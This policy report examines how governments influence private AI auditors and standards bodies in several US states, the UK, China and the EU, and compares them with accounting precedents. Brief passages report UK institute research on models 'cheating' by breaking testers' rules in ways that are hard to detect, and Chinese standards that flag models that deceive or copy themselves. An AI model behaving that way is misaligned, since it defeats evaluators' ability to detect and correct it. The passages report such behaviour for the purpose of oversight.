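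Connecticut gives its officials more freedom. The commissioner of consumer protection may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The commissioner can revoke an approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to guard against and a serious flaw in the IVO's methods is to blame. That gives IVOs a good reason to be strict. But the commissioner can also revoke an approval after deciding that an IVO's participation "would not be in the public interest", and could use this power against an IVO whose report embarrasses a large local employer. The section of the Connecticut General Assembly's act that sets up the pilot doesn't provide for notice or appeal, although the state's general administrative law might. The department also has to run the pilot "within available appropriations", so the state could underfund the programme without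 closing it.

By contrast, Ohio's proposed HB 628 would let the attorney general revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Whether methods are obsolete is a technical judgement, but at least other experts can dispute it.

A government has more leverage over a private certifier when the certifier's licence is more valuable. An early version of SB 813 would have had California's attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That presumption could have saved a developer facing lawsuits a lot of money, so a certifier that lost its designation would have lost most of its appeal to customers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence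 but doesn't settle the case. The agency therefore has less leverage over IVOs, and developers have less reason to hire them.

Connecticut has limited the benefit in another way. A company can use its verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only on the specific risks that the IVO checked. The company can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

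Illinois law requires audits by auditors who are competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but apparently no official controls a list of approved auditors. Officials therefore have no licence to withdraw over a finding they dislike, though a developer can still respond to an unwelcome finding by looking for a more lenient auditor the following year.

### From the licensor to the evaluator

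Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, CAISI would be the main licensor. It has an acting director, and its staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office. If officials controlled CAISI, they could influence private audits without contacting the auditors.

Suppose the draft becomes law with compulsory audits, and the White House wants a favoured developer's new model on the market. It could happen like this:

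1. An official suggests that CAISI narrow the risks that its licensed evaluators must check. CAISI drops a test that the new model would probably fail.
2. A strict evaluator keeps using the test and reports a failure. When CAISI next reviews the evaluator's licence, it finds that the evaluator's methods don't match the criteria.
3. The evaluator loses its licence. Developers need a licensed auditor, so it also loses its customers.
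4. The remaining evaluators notice and stop using the test.
5. Developers choose among the remaining evaluators and favour the most lenient.

Several private firms with no government staff would then approve the model, and no one would have altered a report. The public would probably find this approval more convincing than one from CAISI, because the firms would still look independent. The government and developers would also be pushing in the same direction.

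Other provisions in the draft would make this harder to correct. The draft would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so people injured by a badly audited model could not sue them for carelessness. It would also override some state AI laws. If those included the laws on auditors, an evaluator that CAISI had rejected could not rely on recognition from a state instead.

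CAISI would have a conflict of interest in licensing evaluators even without White House pressure. It tests models itself, and developers can refuse to let it. They might do so if CAISI denied a licence to an evaluator they liked. This is one reason why, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, whoever licenses evaluators should not run evaluations.

The FRONTIER AI Act has a related weakness. The Commerce Department would license the evaluators, and CAISI, which is part of that department, would develop the evaluation frameworks and standards. The commerce secretary could therefore influence both which tests are used and who runs them.

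An evaluator that lost its licence could still resist by testing the model once it was on sale and publishing the results, though without the access that makes a pre-release test valuable. It might also have a better case in court than an evaluator that lost its access after a private call to a developer. Revoking a licence is a formal, dated act for which the licensor may have to give reasons, and a judge could compare those reasons with the published criteria and with the licensor's treatment of other evaluators.

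## How do the United Kingdom and China direct their AI standards and testing bodies?

Britain's AI Security Institute has several times the funding of its American counterpart but no stronger legal basis. Ministers set it up without a statute, and in February 2025 a minister renamed it and narrowed its remit in a single announcement. In China, the state leads the writing of standards and decides which companies have to meet them, so standards bodies there have much less independence to begin with.

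### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. When the institute launched in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. Under its new name, it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

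The institute kept most of its work on dangerous capabilities. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the change, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announces a new team at the institute on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) kept another subject that the word "security" might seem to exclude, the possibility that the danger comes "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

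Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That may describe the staff's work fairly, but the institute's published goal had been wider. In his letter, Kyle leaves bias to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination. As he describes them, none of these programmes is responsible for testing the newest models for bias, so the renaming probably left a gap in testing.

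It was still ordinary oversight. Kyle announced the change, gave his reasons and wrote to Parliament about it, and there is no sign that he was reacting to a finding he disliked. He also told the committee that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from. This is clearly direction, but he promised to place the letter in the libraries of both Houses, where anyone can hold him to it. There is no similar record of the American centre's reported line to the White House.

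The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using advanced AI in defence. A tester that worked for the armed forces would have a reason to test a model less strictly if they wanted to use it. This fear is reasonable, but Kyle's letter describes the joint work as assessing what models can do in dual-use science, which is testing rather than military use, so the fear is unproven.

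The government's commercial interests look like a more immediate problem. The press release that renamed the institute also announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services. The same department therefore tests Anthropic's models and wants Anthropic's help. The government's dependence on developers has since grown. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a new national programme on AI and biosecurity will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

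### Plenty of money, no statute

The institute has not been hollowed out. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, out of £240 million that the government gave it in 2025, and its technical staff at more than 100. The autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to techUK.

The institute's access to models is much less secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute can't compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. It also relies on the goodwill of the US government, which the American export directive of June 2026 put in doubt. In October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute had "once again" received access to major American models before release, which suggests that it had been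 without that access for a while. A foreign government could therefore damage the institute's testing more by restricting access to models than a British minister could by cutting its budget by a third.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the institute's resilience as "strained" because it has no legislative basis, politicians changed its scope, and nothing would replace it if it lost their support. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements. He considers Inspect, the testing software the institute has released for anyone to use, a partial safeguard. Other evaluators could keep running Inspect if the institute closed, though they would not get its access to unreleased models.

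In November 2026 a Commons select committee asked for legislation, and Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises its plan. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. That division is sensible, but if Parliament legislated only for the regulator, the next technology secretary could rewrite the institute's remit as easily as Kyle did.

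### Has it published anything unwelcome?

The institute has published findings that developers would rather not see. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's research on "cheating", in which a model pursues something outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. The institute warned that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

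On 30 November, the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), addressed the risk that AI could soon improve itself without human involvement in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors said they were "highly uncertain" about whether capabilities would outrun human control.

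The letter is weak evidence, though, that the institute is independent of the government. The institute published it because the prime minister asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He quoted it to a parliamentary committee on the same day to support an international agreement that he wanted to lead. Although the letter was unwelcome in Silicon Valley, it was very useful to the prime minister's office. A report that embarrassed ministers, for instance on a model that British departments were about to buy, would be a much better test of the institute's independence.

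Outsiders also can't tell what the institute holds back. Mint reports that the institute's staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries about new models only in private. These agreements are probably a condition of access, since no developer would give an unreleased model to people who were free to discuss it. But they would conceal a finding that ministers had suppressed as effectively as they conceal trade secrets.

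The AI Security Institute is moving closer to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the new vice-chair, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September. Downing Street has said that the institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. A body that helps write the prime minister's standards and advises his officials on them may find it awkward to report later that they don't work.

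### A minister writes to a charity

Kyle could give orders to the AI Security Institute because it is part of his department. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a charity whose trustees owe their duty to its charitable purposes. It leads the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. The Hub helps British companies and researchers find AI standards and take part in drafting them, but it does not write standards itself.

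In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking it to put defence and national security first. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that he also suggested new leadership to match and made further investment depend on the "delivery of the vision". He said that the Turing's longer-term funding could be reviewed the following year; the previous government had given it £100 million in 2024. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* reports that he acknowledged the Turing's independence but said it had to deliver value for money. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes a passage stating that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented". On its face, that would include the Standards Hub.

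The Turing gave way within weeks, agreeing on 15 August to "step up" its defence work (Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025)). The same month, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public money and presiding over a toxic culture. The Commission had opened a compliance case by early September, when the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation (Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025)). Gurr later said that an outside investigation had found "no substance" in the claims, according to HR Grapevine's *‘No substance’* (2025), which doesn't name the investigator. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* reports that an investigation into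 an earlier complaint, made to the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), also found no concerns.

The Turing was already under pressure to change before Kyle, the minister, sent his letter. Ninety-three members of staff had signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership at the end of 2024, and a review for UKRI that year had called for governance changes. Computer Weekly credits Kyle's letter with a transformation that removed 78 projects from the Turing's portfolio. But the BBC reports that the chief scientist had said in April, three months before the letter, that only 22 of 104 projects would continue. Unless ministers were already pressing the Turing in private, it had decided on most of those cuts by itself.

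The letter did change the Turing's purpose, in two steps. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that defence was only one of three "grand challenges", alongside health and the environment (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* then recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". The review praised the Turing's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". Outsiders can check value for money, but strategic alignment is harder to defend as a measure of performance, because a charity that declined the minister's priorities would fail it however good its research was.

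JawaPos' *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026) reports that Gurr left the Alan Turing Institute in April 2026 to chair the competition regulator permanently, and that the new chief executive, George Williamson, came from national security work in government. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that by the end of November a review had found "positive progress" on value for money.

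Nobody has shown that an official altered or suppressed one of the Turing's findings, so this falls short of capture. But the government clearly directed the institute, using little more than a letter and a grant that was due for review. UKRI asked the Turing to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny. A single defence mission makes it more pressing to ask whether researchers can still publish results that their main customer dislikes, and the external advice would help with that if it has any force.

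### Standards under state leadership

In China, the Standardization Administration, part of the state's market regulator, approves the plans for national standards and oversees the committees that draft them. The cybersecurity committee, TC260, also drafts most of the standards on AI safety. Companies, universities and state laboratories sit on TC260, but it takes its direction from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also enforces the rules that the committee interprets.

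A 2017 revision of China's Standardization Law, in force since January 2018, gave private groups some room to set standards. Besides mandatory national standards (prefixed GB) and recommended ones (GB/T), it recognises association standards, which industry associations, learned societies and company alliances can issue for their members or for anyone who wants to adopt them. These standards don't need advance government approval, so an association can respond quickly to a new technology. But officials must guide and supervise the process, and an association standard can't be less strict than a mandatory national one. Private groups can therefore add to the state's requirements or fill gaps between them, but they can do much less than an American committee can.

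China's main standard for chatbots is an example of TC260 filling in the details of government rules. The interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a provider to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules did not specify in detail what the assessment should measure. In October TC260 published a draft that did, with two weeks for comment, and on 29 February 2024 it issued the final text as TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*.

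TC260-003 sets unusually specific requirements. A provider must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, draw at least 1,000 of them for an assessment, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. It must also keep one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

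This technical document formally ranked below a national standard, but companies that wanted to file had strong reason to follow it because it described the assessment officials expected to see. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services. TC260 turned the document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The state published it in April 2025, and it took effect that November.

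A detailed test was in use about six months after the rules that called for it, and a national standard followed within two more years. State leadership deserves credit for that speed. It also deserves credit for a level of adoption that a voluntary committee would be unlikely to achieve, since a company can't safely ignore a "recommended" standard that its regulator uses as a checklist.

The first group of risks on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the state. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and here it also covers the security of the government. The 2024 text told providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these. A model could therefore pass without anyone checking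 it for the dangers that the British institute was founded to study.

Political control of TC260 isn't capture under the definition used for Western bodies, because it didn't divert TC260 from its stated purpose, which included political control of content from the start. The definition covers broken promises of independence, so it is of little use for assessing a body that never promised independence.

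Such a system still allows some independence. Engineers on a committee can argue that a threshold is unworkable, and companies can object to the cost of a test. Ministries also compete for influence over AI standards, which gives experts more than one patron. But a company can't openly dispute the first group of risks, and it has no outside body to appeal to. Readers abroad should probably trust a Chinese pass mark as evidence that a model met the listed tests, but look elsewhere for evidence about anything those tests don't cover.

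### An international network drops the word "safety"

Britain and the United States helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

By then the old name no longer described its two best-known members, because the British one had turned to security and the American one to standards. The European Union's member, the AI Office, is a regulator with a law to enforce. All of them could still use a reliable way to measure what a model can do, and the new name covers only that. It doesn't specify what the measurements are for, which the members would have had trouble agreeing on.

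The narrower aim has some practical merit because institutes can compare methods without sharing a policy, as they did in the July 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and Britain. The members' roles were unequal, however. Adan and colleagues cite the EU AI Office as an example of a member that ran tests designed by others, the reverse of Kenya's position.

Rost is more pessimistic, and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. If he is right, the withdrawal matters more than the loss of one member in ten would suggest, because most of the models the other members want to measure come from American companies.

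## How much control does the European Union have over the private bodies that write its AI standards?

Private committees write the standards for the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which standards gain legal effect. The Commission controls the beginning and end of the process. Its officials attend the meetings where the committees settle the text, but the Commission has no vote there.

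Since 1985, EU legislators have generally written "essential requirements" for products in broad terms and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act does the same for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education and policing. For example, it requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

### From request to legal effect

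| Step | Who decides | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission, with member states' approval | Choose the subjects and the deadline |
| Acceptance | CEN and CENELEC | Nothing: they may refuse |
| Drafting | JTC 21, their joint AI committee | Attend and advise, without a vote |
| Public enquiry and formal vote | National standards bodies | Advise |
| Assessment | Commission | Find the standard inadequate |
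| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | Give the standard legal effect or withhold it |
| Later objection by Parliament or a member state | Commission | Keep, restrict or withdraw the citation |

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and issued an amended request in 2025. JTC 21 had existed since June 2021. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 experts contribute to the committee's work.

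The European Commission can hire outside consultants to assess each standard against a list of criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For the AI standards, the Commission has decided to use its own staff, according to its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows a standard is presumed to comply only once the Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal, and only with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance some other way, but this is riskier and often more expensive. For some biometric systems, a company that doesn't fully apply the standards must also bring in an outside assessor.

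### Advisers who also judge the result

Seven Commission officials have observer status in JTC 21, and five of them come from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The officials explain the law to the drafters and warn them about problems that would prevent citation. The same unit also supplies expertise for the final assessment. If one of these officials objects to a draft, the committee has good reason to change it, whether or not the official can vote.

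The European Commission maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. In practice, technical content and legal compliance are hard to separate. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what they covered. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, as a way to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the standard's idea of risk differed too much from the Act's.

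The officials are partly directing the drafters, but this isn't capture so far as anyone has shown, because the stated purpose of the standards is to fill in the Act and the officials are holding the drafters to that purpose. It would become capture if the officials used their position to get a favoured company a looser standard than the Act supports. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, because JTC 21's working documents are confidential.

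### A threat the Commission has not carried out

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if CEN and CENELEC refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline, don't follow the terms of the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard appears in the Official Journal and none is likely to appear there within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the specifications.

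According to the European Commission's *Article 41*, a system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company that departs from the specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which makes them harder to ignore than a harmonised standard.

Like other threats to take over a late standard, this one encourages a committee to write what officials will accept. The provision on fundamental rights gives the Commission the most influence over content, because the Commission can start the process if it thinks, for example, that a standard on bias deals "insufficiently" with discrimination, which is partly a matter of opinion.

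So far the threat has been weak. In February 2026, when the standards were already late, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. One reason may be the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, under which the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity. The Commission may also lack the people, since a dozen reviewers can't easily replace a committee that draws on more than 1,000 experts. Still, it seems to want the power, because in May 2025 it proposed adding the same fallback to many other product laws.

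### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

The Commission's first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. Shortly after the Act's adoption in 2024, the Commission's research centre, the JRC, warned that drafting was slower than expected. Committee members had often struggled to agree even on which standards to start and what each should cover. CEN and CENELEC then aimed for the end of 2025, according to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act*, and later for the last quarter of 2026.

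On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed any new JTC 21 project that did not directly serve the Commission's request, though they acknowledged that some of these projects met a market need. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, reports that the pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over.

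In mid-October the boards also made two changes to how JTC 21 would finish its drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would complete the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the standard's next version.

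Several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from several key people involved.

Their complaint was reasonable, because someone who finds a serious mistake during the enquiry may see the standard published without a correction. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but the committee's own procedure would still have missed the mistake. A small drafting group also probably favours organisations that can pay an expert to work on a draft for weeks, which most charities can't.

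CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. They did need to move quickly, because companies would soon have to comply with a law whose technical details nobody had settled. The boards also announced the measures and gave their reasons.

The Commission had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, but their boards made the decision. Nothing suggests that the Commission wanted any particular wording. Even so, a government's deadline led private bodies to relax their own due process, and a government could use the same kind of pressure for worse purposes.

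### The law waits for the standards

The standards were still not ready in time, so the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems through its Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and toys. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively.

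When the Commission proposed the change, its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that "standards, specifications and guidelines" had to be ready before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Commission had wanted the power to start the duties earlier if it decided there was enough support. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. The fixed dates spare the Commission from industry pressure over when to declare the standards ready, and they prevent JTC 21 from postponing the law again just by being late.

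The delay may also permanently exempt some systems. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) explains that a system on the market before the new date doesn't have to comply unless someone significantly modifies it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply from the end of 2030. A company could therefore sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep it outside the Act for years.

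Private committees had considerable power over the state, because their slowness helped change which systems the law covers. Some companies with seats on JTC 21 stood to gain from a delay. No one has shown that these companies caused the delay, and the JRC's explanation, that people disagreed about a difficult new subject, is plausible.

JTC 21 produced its first standard to support the Act in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to organise its compliance. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

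The more contentious standards have taken longer. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, listed these subjects as still in development:

- risk management
- logging, transparency and human oversight
- cybersecurity
- bias
- the quality of datasets
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies

### When a private standard becomes law

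The Commission has tightened its supervision partly because of a dispute about a cracked building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction blamed the damage on stone bought from a supplier, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether that court could interpret a document written by a private body. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice said that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it.

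One of the Court's reasons was that the Commission starts, manages and monitors the development of such standards. The Commission can hardly rely on that reasoning without supervising the committees. If a standard doesn't meet the legislation's requirements, a company or a citizen may challenge it in court, and the Commission will have to defend its decision to cite the standard.

After the judgment, the European Commission revised its template for requests and wrote guidance for the officials who check standards. It also moved the references from the Official Journal's information series to its legislation series. The Commission says it keeps improving its reviews to avoid legal challenges. A private body can therefore lose independence because its work has gained legal effect, even if no official intends to weaken it.

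The second case was about who may read the standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the Court ruled against the Commission. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

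The ruling benefits the public but creates a problem for the standards bodies, because CEN and CENELEC's national members sell copies of the standards. If free access reduces those sales, they may need more public money, which would give the Commission another means of influence.

The judgment left open whether the public may also see how a standard was developed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for JTC 21's minutes and the affiliations of its experts. The Commission replied that it didn't hold them. It also argues that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, and that it would have to refuse access to preparatory material to protect CEN-CENELEC's business. Even on the committee's internal platform, officials can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

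The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In a letter of April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had the legal means to demand more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced.

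Publishing minutes and affiliations would help expose pressure from companies and officials. But an engineer may be less willing to contradict an employer or a ministry on the record. Publishing affiliations seems easier to justify than publishing every remark.

In June 2025 the Commission finished evaluating the Standardisation Regulation, the 2012 law that governs the procedure, and it has said it will revise the law. A revision could give the Commission a clear power to require such disclosures. It could also make the standards bodies more dependent on the Commission, for instance by making common specifications easier to adopt.

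### Votes for national bodies

The EU has already changed the Regulation once to limit the influence of companies. The change was aimed at ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, which companies can join directly and where larger ones have more votes. In February 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies representing all the other interested parties.

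Under an amendment adopted that December, only national standards bodies may now accept or refuse a Commission request for standards, approve the projects needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The amendment changed little for JTC 21, because the Commission had sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC and not to ETSI, and those two organisations already consisted of national bodies.

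The amendment took power from companies without giving the Commission a vote. It applied to all requested standards, whatever their content, so it looks much more like oversight than capture. But some national bodies are government agencies, so the amendment also gave those governments more say. Companies can still influence the vote by sending employees to the national committees that decide how each body votes.

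### The Code of Practice

The Act handles general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, differently. Thirteen independent experts invited by the Commission chaired the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and about 1,000 people and organisations contributed. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

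The Commission formally had more control over the Code than it has over JTC 21. Its AI Office picked the chairs and organised the work, and the Commission assessed whether the result was adequate. The Commission could have imposed common rules if the Code had failed. The chairs' independence rested mainly on their reputations and their freedom to object in public.

Yet outsiders could follow the Code's progress more easily than JTC 21's. The AI Office named the chairs and published three drafts, so anyone could see when a commitment disappeared between versions and ask why. JTC 21 is formally more independent, but it circulates its working drafts privately.

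The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act until a standard is available, but it creates no presumption of compliance. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and explain to the AI Office how it does so, which gives developers a strong incentive to sign.

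### Who decides how much bias is too much?

By contrast, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that private bodies have too much power. They said much of the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Civil society groups have little influence in these bodies, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards they produce.

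Bias in hiring software shows why this matters. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women. Engineers can measure the difference, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a judgment about discrimination, which they were not elected to make. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* similarly says that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

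*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that EU standards bodies typically avoid hard normative questions. A committee might therefore write a bias standard that has companies measure and document bias but sets no limit on it. Each company would then choose its own limit, so private parties would still be deciding about rights.

The Commission's checklist makes this harder because a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. Setting a limit on bias comes close to interpreting discrimination law, but without a limit in the standard, the choice is left to the company.

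Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, but the European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login, and a headcount would not show who does most of the drafting.

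As a counterweight, the EU funds consumer, environmental and trade union groups to work on standards of all kinds. Their annual grants average €1.37 million, €833,000 and €366,000 respectively. A small-business association that also receives EU money leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management and risk. These groups can speak and object but cannot vote on the final standard, and they depend on the Commission for much of their funding.

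If the Commission took over such decisions through common specifications, it would have a better democratic mandate than a committee of engineers, though not a very direct one. Member states would vote on the text, but Parliament would not have to approve it. Parliament does not make the final decision on harmonised standards either, because it can only object after they are cited, and the Commission then decides.

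Parliament and the Council could answer some of these questions themselves. They did so for general-purpose models by writing into the Act that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They set no comparable limit for bias in high-risk systems.

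## What happened when governments pressed accounting standard-setters?

Accounting is a close comparison for AI safety testing because private boards write the rules, governments enforce them, and the companies that must follow them often dislike the results. It also has a much longer record. *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) describes 35 cases since the 1940s in which companies, trade associations or governments pressed a board not to issue a standard, usually with open or implied threats.

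In recent decades, American companies that disliked a proposed standard have increasingly complained to Congress. This makes the cases harder to classify, because a politician who threatens a board may be pursuing the government's own interests or using its power on behalf of an industry.

### The investment tax credit, 1962 to 1971

In 1962 the Kennedy administration persuaded Congress to give companies a tax credit for buying new machinery. Accountants then had to decide when a company should count the credit as profit. Suppose a company buys a $1 million machine that will last ten years, and a 7% credit cuts its taxes by $70,000, whichever accounting method it uses. Under the "flow-through" method, it adds the whole $70,000 to its first year's profit. Under the "deferred" method, it treats the machine as having cost $930,000, which lowers depreciation expense and so raises profit by $7,000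 a year for ten years.

The Accounting Principles Board, a committee of the American accountants' professional association, chose the deferred method in December 1962 by 14 votes to 6, the narrowest margin its two-thirds rule allowed. Officials and companies protested that firms would invest less if the credit couldn't raise profits immediately, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*.

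The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has legal authority over the accounts of public companies, usually left such questions to the profession. This time its chief accountant told the board during its deliberations that he preferred immediate recognition. In January 1963 the SEC announced that it would accept either method. It didn't need to threaten the board, because companies could ignore a standard that the SEC didn't enforce. In March 1964 the board gave in and declared both methods acceptable.

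The SEC was only partly responsible for this defeat. Each of the eight largest audit firms had a representative on the board, and four of those eight had voted against the standard. *The Accounting Principles Board and Differences and Inconsistencies in Accounting Practice*, a 1965 appraisal by Sprouse and Vagts, reports that the dissenting firms were openly considering ignoring the standard before the SEC acted. The board might have held out if the profession had been united behind it. Leonard Spacek, a board member who dissented from the retreat, complained that neither the board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors.

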